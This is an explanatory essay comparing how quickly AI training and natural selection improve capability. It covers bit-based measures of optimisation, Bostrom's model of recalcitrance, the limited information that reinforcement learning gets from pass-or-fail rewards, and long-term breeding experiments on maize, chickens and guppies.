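# Optimisation pressure on a single objective and the speed of building capable AI systems

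## What optimisation pressure means and why it matters for forecasts

Engineers build modern AI systems by search. They choose a quantity that a computer can measure, such as how badly a program predicts the next word of a text, and a training procedure then repeatedly alters the program to improve that quantity. Natural selection, which produced human intelligence, also works by trying variants and keeping some of them, but intelligence was never its target. The question is how much faster the engineers' search runs, and what that implies for how soon highly capable AI could arrive.

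The first nervous systems probably appeared in the late Ediacaran, a geological period that ended about 539 million years ago, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, argues for the same period but calls the timing contested. If that dating is right, natural selection took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to people. Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, two months after the previous version (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

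This comparison overstates the engineers' speed because it sets an upgrade to a working model against the evolution of brains from nothing. A fairer comparison would start around 1950, when Alan Turing proposed machines that learn. That still gives 76 years against more than 500 million, a ratio of about seven million to one. But the engineers had human brains to think with and human writing to train models on, while natural selection had to produce the brains first. Natural selection also tested vast numbers of animals in parallel, so the amount of computation it used matters as well as the time it took.

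In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits, and that sixty people might write it by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He preferred to write a simple "child" program, teach it, then try another and see whether it learned better. He likened this process to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up.

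Turing hoped that an experimenter could improve a program faster than evolution would, for two reasons. The experimenter can measure an advantage quickly by testing the program, whereas under natural selection an advantage shows up only in who leaves descendants. The experimenter can also choose the mutations. Someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, without waiting for the right random mutation. Turing had taught a child machine a few things himself, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

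### Objectives, pressure and search

A search process produces candidates, compares them and uses the comparison to decide what to try next. The candidates may be animals, chess moves or settings of a computer program. The objective is the quantity that people set the process to raise or lower, such as prediction error or games won. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process favours candidates that score better on the objective. A team that generates a hundred answers to a question and trains its model on the best one applies more pressure than a team that generates two and trains on the better one. If all hundred answers are poor, the extra pressure does little to improve the model.

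Writers often contrast this with "undirected" search, a term for several processes that have little in common except that none has a fixed target for the ability in question. The simplest is random search, which tries candidates without regard to earlier results. Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the 31st try, while drawing numbers at random, with repeats allowed, takes about 150 tries on average. Turing nonetheless favoured the random method where there are many solutions, because an orderly search may start with an enormous stretch that contains none.

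Natural selection differs from random search because, although mutations are random, variants that leave more offspring spread. The pressure can be severe, but it acts on reproduction, so better problem-solving spreads only where it leads to more descendants. Which traits help also changes over time, since a change of climate or a new predator can turn a useful trait into a burden.

Novelty search, a method from computer science, is different again. The program keeps candidates that behave unlike any it has kept before, whether or not they do anything useful. Its objective is to find new behaviour, with no fixed target. Showing that a training method beats random guessing is therefore not evidence that it would beat natural selection or novelty search.

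### How engineers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number. These numbers, together with a few other adjustable ones, are the model's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first.

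In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of one). Its error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. In base 2, a probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. The pretraining loss is the average error on text held out of training.

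The procedure that lowers the error is gradient descent. For each parameter it computes the slope, meaning how much the error would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − step size × slope

Gradient descent does this for every parameter at once, using roughly three times the arithmetic of making the prediction alone. Evolutionary search on a computer varies candidates at random, scores each one as a whole and builds on the better ones. The score shows how well a candidate did, but not which of its billions of parameters were responsible. Gradient descent is close to a mechanical version of Turing's experimenter, who traces a weakness to its cause before choosing the mutation.

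According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a model sees billions or trillions of examples. Developers measure this work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is essentially one addition or multiplication. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the same experts' estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many.

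After pretraining comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score may come from human judges, or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. The drawback, which Turing noted in 1950, is that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of them applied. A long task that ends in a pass or a fail yields at most one bit, whereas pretraining supplies a correction at every piece of text. But RL optimises directly for success at the task, while pretraining optimises only for resemblance to existing writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later stage of training and from extra computing when models are used, rather than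 from larger models alone.

Training aims to lower a model's prediction error, which is not the same as intelligence. The model picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning because they lower the error, much as animals evolved brains because brains helped them reproduce. Training differs from natural selection less in aiming at intelligence than in keeping its objective fixed throughout a run and making each correction in a direction expected to lower the error. Engineers also carry out a second, slower search that does target something like intelligence, in which they test finished models for the abilities they want and decide what to train next.

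### Measuring optimisation in bits

If one search is to count as stronger than another, there has to be some unit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested one. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how good they are for the purpose in hand, and find the share that is at least as good as the outcome the process achieved. Then

optimisation in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

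An outcome scores about 20 bits if only one in a million possible outcomes would be as good, and about 40 bits if only one in a trillion would. Each additional bit halves that share, so random search needs twice as many tries on average. The share also depends on a baseline, which is an assumption about how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offers the measure as a conceptual standard.

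Its main weakness for forecasting is that it ignores the time and resources a search takes. Toby, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, illustrated this with two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can achieve it. The second is to output ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task is far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a short program comes readily to mind. It would be the harder task for a searcher that guessed at random and checked each guess with a tester whose workings it couldn't see.

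That reply is fair, but it leaves out what a forecaster needs, because how hard a target is to hit depends on the searcher, and the bits describe only the target. Another commenter there separates power, which an observer can measure from the results, from effort or pressure, which depends on the searcher and the resources each round of its search uses. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked whether the measure should be bits per second. He immediately saw that the score would then rise with clock speed, even though running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

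### Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put time in directly. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) models the growth of a machine's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" differently from Yudkowsky, to mean the effort that people, and eventually the system itself, put into making the system smarter. "Recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, goes through his estimates of recalcitrance for different routes to greater intelligence. Improving human minds through diet and public health brings steeply diminishing returns. Recalcitrance may be low for hardware, since a project can buy more of it. Bostrom found recalcitrance hard to judge for AI algorithms, but thought it could be very low if one last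 insight were missing while everything else was ready. He expected effort to increase once machines reached human level, and to increase faster past a "crossover" point, where the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He concluded that going from human-level to radically superhuman machines would more likely take minutes to years than decades.

None of that conclusion comes from the formula, which the guide marks as true by definition. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom supplies no units for any of its terms, and shows how much depends on what one assumes about the bottom one. Let I stand for intelligence, and let effort be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

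dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. With α at 0.1 a year, β at zero and k at 1, it doubles about every seven years. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence as well:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

As I grows, the rate approaches α/γ, a fixed amount per year. Growth therefore becomes linear rather than explosive, even though the system is still working to improve itself.

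Benthall is not quite right that Bostrom overlooked this second case. Several of the routes in the reading guide have diminishing returns, and *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) reply to another critic, quotes Bostrom's warning that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of information processing. MIRI adds that he meant the equations as illustrations and treated intelligence as a single number only for simplicity. Benthall argues that a program has difficulty improving its own predictions because it cannot make an exact calculation more accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, and new data has to come from outside. This holds for a program with fixed hardware and no outside data, but AI companies buy chips and collect data. His argument therefore limits improvement through software alone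 and does not settle whether AI progress as a whole is limited.

The speed of progress alone does not show whether the work is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. That pace could come from constant difficulty, or from effort and difficulty both growing rapidly. The two explanations lead to quite different forecasts of progress once spending on chips levels off. More effort also does not always bring faster progress. The reading guide compared funding for renewable energy, which jumped around 1980, with measures of technical progress and found surprisingly little relationship.

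The formula is useful mainly for sorting evidence into findings about how much effort goes in and findings about how much improvement each unit of effort produces. Mathematical theory and selective breeding can show how far one round of selection moves a population. The evolutionary record can show how much effort it took to produce intelligence through a search that wasn't aiming for it. Controlled machine-learning experiments can isolate the effect of changing the method, the objective or the compute. Records of real AI development can show how fast capability has risen and what went into it, but they can't cleanly separate the effects of the different inputs. Forecasting models can turn those records into dates, which are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about recalcitrance.

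## What theory says one round of search can achieve

Bostrom's formula does not specify how much improvement each unit of effort produces. For idealised searches, mathematics can provide an upper limit on how much one round of trials can contribute. These limits differ by many orders of magnitude between methods, and real searches often fall well short of them.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

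By Yudkowsky's measure, a breeder who keeps the better half of a flock applies at most one bit of selection in that round, and a breeder who keeps the best animal in a thousand applies about ten bits.

The same arithmetic holds for AI training runs. Suppose a team trains N models without feedback on which answers are right, then checks the answers and keeps the best model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that this choice conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what is right, or three bits for the best of eight runs. The proof covers only the choice. A team gets more information if it also reads the full scores or used the answers earlier to decide how to train.

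The bits gained from a single round grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 1,000 candidates to 2,000 adds just one bit. A single round needs 1,024 tests to gain ten bits, while ten rounds that each keep the better of two variants can gain up to ten bits from 20 tests. Repeated rounds have this advantage only if each one starts from the last winner and produces new variation that can still improve on it.

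The number of bits also doesn't measure how much better the winner is. Choosing the best of eight runs is three bits of selection. This could double the score if one of the runs happens upon a method that works, but it achieves nothing if all eight are alike.

### Limits on the speed of evolution

The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genome would arise by chance. A better version of a gene spreads because carriers of the old version leave fewer descendants, and Kimura called the resulting loss of fitness the substitutional load. He showed that information accumulates in proportion to it:

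bits per generation = load / ln 2

Kimura put the load at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that at this rate, today's animals have accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

R. P. Worden reached a similar result in "A Speed Limit for Evolution" (1995). He counted the information that shows up in an organism's traits, and concluded that the limit for any one part of the organism is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. Yudkowsky gives a simple version of the argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a couple has 16 children and the population is stable, two survive to reproduce, which is three bits of selection. He estimates that mammals get about one bit per generation, divided among all the genes under selection in the species.

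*No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that Worden's limit rises with the logarithm of the selection pressure, and that selection pressure is not tightly bounded. If a fish lays a million eggs and two survive, the limit is about 19 bits. But most of the eggs probably die through bad luck rather than bad genes, so the actual selection is much weaker.

In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay modelled a genome as a string of G binary digits, with fitness equal to the number of correct digits. Each generation produces twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. With mutation alone, the population gains roughly one bit per generation at best, because mutations frequent enough to make the children differ usefully also damage digits that were already correct. With sexual recombination, which shuffles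 the parents' digits, the gain rises to the order of √G bits per generation.

Shuffling has this effect because it makes children differ in many digits at once without making them worse on average. With a million digits, half of them right, free shuffling gives the number of right digits per child a standard deviation of about 500, so keeping the better half of the children raises the average by several hundred digits. A sexual population could then get all million digits right in a few thousand generations, while one relying on mutation would need about a million generations.

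This is consistent with the rule that keeping the better half gains one bit. That rule applies to a single choice between two rivals, and selection makes many such choices across a population in each generation. Without sex, most of these choices have no lasting effect, because one lineage eventually replaces the others and their good mutations are lost. Recombination can bring good genes from different survivors together in one descendant.

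MacKay's result depends on a large population, free shuffling of every digit and an unchanging target. Above all, it depends on additive fitness, which means that each digit helps or harms regardless of the rest. Worden replied that additive fitness is so unrealistic that the result applies to no actual organism. He has a point, because shuffling keeps separating genes that help only in combination.

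Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, settle part of the dispute with a bound that doesn't need additive fitness. They measure information as how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Then

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size and C expresses, in bits, how unequal the animals' expected reproductive success is. The factor k is 1 for asexual species, and 2 where selection acts on both parents. Kimura's and Worden's limits correspond roughly to C alone, so the general ceiling is higher by a factor of N.

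Populations approach the higher ceiling only when selection on each gene is weak. If only carriers of one new gene reproduce, the gene takes over in a single generation, but most of the selection goes into making the takeover fast. A slight advantage over many generations would raise the gene's chance of spreading with far less selection. Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely shuffling genes, each under slight selection. Each gene held about 0.09 bits of information and together they held 88 bits, which required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Breeders face a related trade-off, since very harsh selection increases the immediate response but uses up the genetic diversity needed for later progress.

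For an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier adaptation. Still, 600 bits is about 2,000 times Kimura's figure, so the claim that evolution cannot exceed one bit per generation is not a safe basis for a forecast.

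### Random probes and gradients

A breeder learns which animals did better, but not which gene to change. To compare search methods by the information they get from each trial, mathematicians treat the problem as a black box. As *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a method queries a point and receives only the objective's value there, or its value and slope. Mathematicians judge the method by how many queries it needs on the hardest problem in a given class.

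Consider a model with n parameters whose loss has gradient g, the list of slopes for all the parameters. A searcher without the gradient picks a random direction u, of length one, and measures the slope along it, which is g·u. Along any n perpendicular directions, the squared slopes add up to |g|². A random direction favours none of them, so on average

(g·u)² = |g|² / n

If the loss has the same curvature L in every direction, the best step along the gradient g lowers it by |g|²/2L. The best step along a random unit direction u lowers it by (g·u)²/2L, which is on average 1/n as much for a model with n parameters. The reduction is proportional to the slope times the length of the step, and both are typically about 1/√n as large along u.

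Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*. For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and where any local minimum is also the global minimum, methods that probe random directions usually need at most n times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. This upper limit holds for both smooth and kinked functions, and a particular problem may need fewer steps.

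In a model with a billion parameters, a random probe makes on average a billionth of the progress of a gradient step. The probe takes two predictions, one on each side of the current point, while a gradient step takes about as much arithmetic as three. Per unit of arithmetic, the gradient step therefore makes about 670 million times as much progress. A training run that takes a month with gradients would take about 56 million years with random probes on the same machines. More machines could test many directions at once, and a billion perpendicular probes would recover the whole gradient, but the total arithmetic would not fall.

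The calculation shows why engineers with billions of parameters to set want gradients whenever they can get them. It doesn't measure how much less efficient natural selection is than gradient descent. Animal populations test many variants in parallel and recombine the successes, and nobody knows what value of n to use for them. A neural network's loss also isn't convex.

People who train neural networks can obtain gradients with little computation because they know every operation inside the network, and so can trace an error back through each one. The limits on black-box methods are so severe because these methods cannot use a problem's structure. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example of interior-point methods, which generally outperformed black-box methods that mathematicians had proved optimal. The proofs were correct, but they applied only to methods without access to the problem's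 internal structure, which interior-point methods used.

### When only a few directions matter

The factor of n assumed that the loss curves equally in every direction. Suppose instead that it curves sharply in a few and is almost flat in the rest. A random step still moves mostly in irrelevant directions, but where the loss is flat this does little harm, so the searcher can take much longer steps. Repeating the calculation with unequal curvatures gives a slowdown of approximately

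r = (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / (largest curvature)

If all the curvatures are equal, r equals n. If a billion-parameter model has a hundred sharply curved directions and the others are nearly flat, r is about a hundred.

Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, proved a result of this kind and tested the idea. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further for a particular purpose. Their method, MeZO, nudges all the parameters both ways along one random direction, compares the losses and moves the parameters toward the lower one. It fine-tuned models of up to 66 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as ordinary gradient training on many tasks. A slowdown by a factor of billions would have made this impossible. MeZO needed far more steps than gradient training, and it relied on phrasing each task as text for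 the model to complete, a form the model had already learned in pretraining.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the search space by freezing a model of about 7 billion parameters and training just 13 numbers, which control fixed random patterns of change to the model's weights. Training these numbers with RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Another group measured the same model's starting score at 88%, which would make the gain much smaller. But across six mathematics benchmarks, training the 13 numbers raised the average from 40% to 50%, and training every parameter raised it to only 55%.

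Morris and colleagues trained with gradients, so their experiment shows how small a useful search space can be, but not that random probes would find the answer. They note that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems. Both studies start from a model that already has most of the relevant ability, and a small adjustment may be enough to bring it out. Neither study gives reason to think that a few directions would suffice for pretraining from random parameters, when the network still has to learn language and facts. The reply therefore weakens the case against trial and error for the last stage of training, but leaves it mostly intact for pretraining.

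### Bits from a pass or a fail

RL is a hybrid. It uses gradients to change the model, but what it learns about the task comes from trial and error. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result gives a learner the most information, one bit on average, when half the attempts succeed. If 1% succeed, the average is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure. A learner that sees the right answer instead gains −log₂ p bits, where p is its chance of finding that answer by itself, so it gains more from answers it was less likely to find.

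| Chance of a right answer | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained model guessing the next token (a piece of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Pretraining gives the model the correct answer at every token, while RL on a hard problem gives it one result after thousands of tokens.

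Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much information a model can gain per token from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, he puts the maximum at 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run, once the model can predict much of the text. In RL, a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task, which might take a million tokens, yields at most 0.000001. Ord concludes that the move to RL has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The gap should widen as developers train on longer tasks, unless they find ways to score the work before it is finished.

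Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters and to have been trained on about 10^13 tokens. At about 30 bits of storage per parameter, this gives 3 bits per token. Thirty bits is probably too generous, since experiments have found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would allow only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still be ahead by a factor of about 2,000 on a 10,000-token problem.

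John Schulman and Thinking Machines (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, prove the limit for policy-gradient methods, the usual form of RL for language models. In outline, each update is

update = (direction that makes this attempt likelier) × (score − average score)

The direction depends only on the model and what it has just written. Only the score depends on what the task rewards, so the update cannot contain more information about the task than the score does, however many parameters it changes. Schulman and Thinking Machines stress that other kinds of RL might extract more information. For instance, a system that also learns to predict its surroundings gets information from everything it observes.

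They used the bit count to predict how little of a model RL needs to change. Their training run had about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits. LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters, adds 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model at its smallest setting, and training only those matched training the full model. This result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because 3 million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

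The 13-number experiment is a more severe test. Its 90,000 attempts gave at most 90,000 bits of reward, yet the final change to the model fitted into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Evidently a few hundred bits can change a pretrained model's performance a great deal.

### What a bit is worth

Counting bits can give absurd results if every bit is treated as equally useful. Kimura's figure for half a billion years of animal evolution is 10^8 bits. At 3 bits per token, a model would take in that many bits from 33 million tokens, or a few hundred books, yet nobody expects training on so little text to achieve what animal evolution did. The genome's bits help to build a body and a brain that can learn, while many of the text's bits record only a writer's choice between synonyms.

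Ord accepts that the value of information varies, and contrasts a task's result, which is almost always relevant to the task, with the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this difference to give a fuller reply. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but the few that bear on a given task get lost among the rest, whereas every bit of an RL reward is about the task. The essay's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation gives a signal at every token and should win easily if signal density were what mattered.

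Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it right, so a model learning to imitate it has to absorb the phrasing along with the reasoning. In RL, the model makes many attempts at each problem. Features that lead to success repeatedly coincide with high scores, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. In their experiment, training the same 13 parameters gave 83% accuracy on GSM8K with imitation of worked solutions and 91% with RL.

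The essay also notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining never does. This argument is weaker, because one RL step can include hundreds of attempts, each thousands of tokens long, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the amount of computing.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also states a limit to the reply. If a model never succeeds at a task, its failures carry no information, however relevant a success would have been. RL therefore works only on a model that can already do the task some of the time, and it could not teach a model language from nothing. Developers get round this by first training the model on text that resembles the desired behaviour, so that it succeeds often enough for RL to work. Early game-playing systems had no such preparation and needed enormous amounts of play to learn games that people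 pick up in minutes.

The claim that every bit of reward is relevant also assumes that the reward is accurate. A human judgement between two answers gives at most one bit of information about which is better, and careless judging can bring that close to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that labels can be as random as a coin toss when judges split evenly because they were hardly paying attention, even though an even split looks like the most informative case.

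Richer feedback would raise the limit on what one round can achieve. According to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written comments could carry up to about 17,600. The second figure assumes that every possible string of tokens is equally likely, including gibberish. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the comments would carry around 3,000 bits. Only part of that would help the model improve, but even a small part could help far more than a single score.

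Ord attributes RL's success to its teaching narrow skills in depth, whereas pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, one of which was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses against a child. He also connects RL's shortage of information with its returns to scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he estimates that it takes 10,000 times more RL training to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is used, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind such estimates thin. If Ord is right about breadth, RL could quickly take AI systems past human level on tasks that a computer can score, but abilities that developers don't train directly would improve more slowly than they did when developers were mainly scaling up pretraining.

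## Breeding animals and plants for a single trait

Breeding is close to a controlled test of what a fixed objective does to biological evolution. Genes mutate, recombine and pass from parents to offspring as they do in the wild, but the breeder chooses the trait that determines which individuals reproduce, and can keep selecting for it for decades. The test is imperfect because breeders also protect their animals from hunger and predators.

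### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the gain from one generation of selection with

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the chosen parents lies above the population average. The response, R, is how far the average of their offspring lies above that same population average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on predictably. The rest of the variation comes from environment, chance and combinations of genes that break up in each generation.

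S depends on how choosy the breeder is. If the trait follows a bell curve, S is the standard deviation multiplied by the selection intensity, which is 2.06 when the breeder keeps the top 5%. Take a trait with an average of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.4. The top 5% average 120.6, so S is 20.6 and

R = 0.4 × 20.6 ≈ 8.2

The next generation therefore averages about 108. Stricter selection brings diminishing returns. Keeping the best half of the animals (one bit of selection) would raise the average by 3.2 units, and keeping the best one in a thousand (ten bits) would raise it by about 13.5, which is only about four times the gain for ten times as many bits.

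Now suppose the breeder wants to improve nine traits equally. The traits are independent of one another, and each has the same heritability and standard deviation as before. The breeder adds up each animal's nine scores and keeps the top 5% of totals. The standard deviation of a sum of n independent traits grows with √n, so for nine traits it is 30, and the chosen parents' total lies 61.8 units above average. Split nine ways, that is 6.9 units per trait, a third of the 20.6 that the breeder got by selecting on one. In general

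gain per trait = h² × intensity × standard deviation / √n

Selecting for nine traits at once improves each by 2.7 units a generation, compared with 8.2 for a trait selected alone, though the nine gains add up to about 25. Selecting for one trait therefore triples its rate of gain but gives up the progress in the other eight.

Natural selection acts on every trait that affects survival and reproduction. If learning ability were one of a hundred independent and equally important traits, the formula implies that it would improve a tenth as fast as under a breeder who selected equally hard for learning alone. This tenfold advantage is large, though much smaller than the number of traits might suggest. Chance also affects which organisms survive in nature, which would widen the breeder's advantage.

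### A century of maize and fifty years of chickens

C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize for protein and oil at the University of Illinois in 1896. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, he bred one strain from the highest-protein ears of a variety called Burr's White and another from the lowest-protein ears. Hopkins and his successors did the same for oil, and repeated the selection in every generation.

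The original maize had 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. After 100 generations, the high-protein strain had 32% protein and the low-protein strain had 4%, while the high-oil strain had 20% oil and the low-oil strain had 1%, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that by 2005, after more than 100 generations, the low strains had reached a limit but the high strains had not. The low-oil strain's oil content was too close to zero for breeders to measure accurately. Even the low strains kept useful variation for a long time. When researchers reversed the direction of selection at generation 48, the strains responded rapidly, according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*.

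The high strains ended far outside the range of the original plants without needing new genes. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes an analysis that traced the difference in oil content to at least 50 regions of the genome, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that 50 genes each come in two versions, and a plant has an even chance of carrying the oil-raising version of each. About one plant in 10^15 would carry all 50. Selection makes the oil-raising versions more common in every generation, until plants routinely carry combinations that would never have occurred by chance.

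The breeder's equation did not forecast this experiment well. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) compared predictions with results over 61 generations. Extending the trend lines gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least nine of twelve cases, and a selection-response formula was also generally unsatisfactory. The breeder's equation describes one generation, but over many generations selection changes the variation and heritability used in the equation.

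The results of selection depend on the method as well as on how long breeders persist. Breeders in Beijing raised the oil content of another maize population from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. That is about 0.6 percentage points per cycle, compared with about 0.15 in Illinois. *An 11-bp Insertion in Zea mays fatb Reduces the Palmitic Acid Content* attributes the faster gain to more directed selection, but the two programmes started from different maize, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

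Martin Zuidhof's team at the University of Alberta raised three strains of meat chicken with the same feed and housing. Breeders had stopped selecting one strain in 1957 and another in 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams, respectively. The 2005 birds also needed a third less feed for each gram they gained. Because the birds were raised in the same conditions, the differences are due to breeding, although the diet followed recommendations for the modern strain and may have suited it best.

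These weights imply increases of about 3.4% a year up to 1978 and 3.2% a year afterwards, so progress had barely slowed. The team also estimated mature weights, which rose from 2.4 kg in the 1957 strain to 7.1 kg in the 2005 strain, or by about 11 times the standard deviation among the 1957 birds. At the worked example's rate of 0.82 standard deviations a generation, that increase would take about 13 generations. Breeders had 48 years, and chickens can reproduce within a year. Progress was probably slower than in the example partly because breeders were also selecting for other traits, such as feed efficiency and breast meat.

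Chickens respond quickly to selection partly because they have so many young. A hen can produce about 120 a year and a cock close to 1,000, whereas a cow may have one calf, so a chicken breeder can be far choosier about which birds to breed. But steady progress can reach a physical limit. According to a calculation in *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, chickens growing at the apparent biological maximum would reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds, which take 34 or 35 days.

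### Breeding for brains and learning

Intelligence is harder to select for than weight because it is harder to measure. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for brain weight relative to body length. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then dissected the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes three separate populations of 75 pairs, with selection from the top and bottom quarters in the first round.

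After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. These figures compare lines bred in opposite directions, so they overstate how far either line moved from the original population.

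The larger brains did bring some benefit. Large-brained females were better at telling different numbers of symbols apart to find food, and *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed the link between brain size and learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended it. But when researchers gave 96 females from the seventh generation a test in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict their learning strategy. Selecting for brain size therefore seems to have improved some kinds of learning, but not necessarily intelligence in general.

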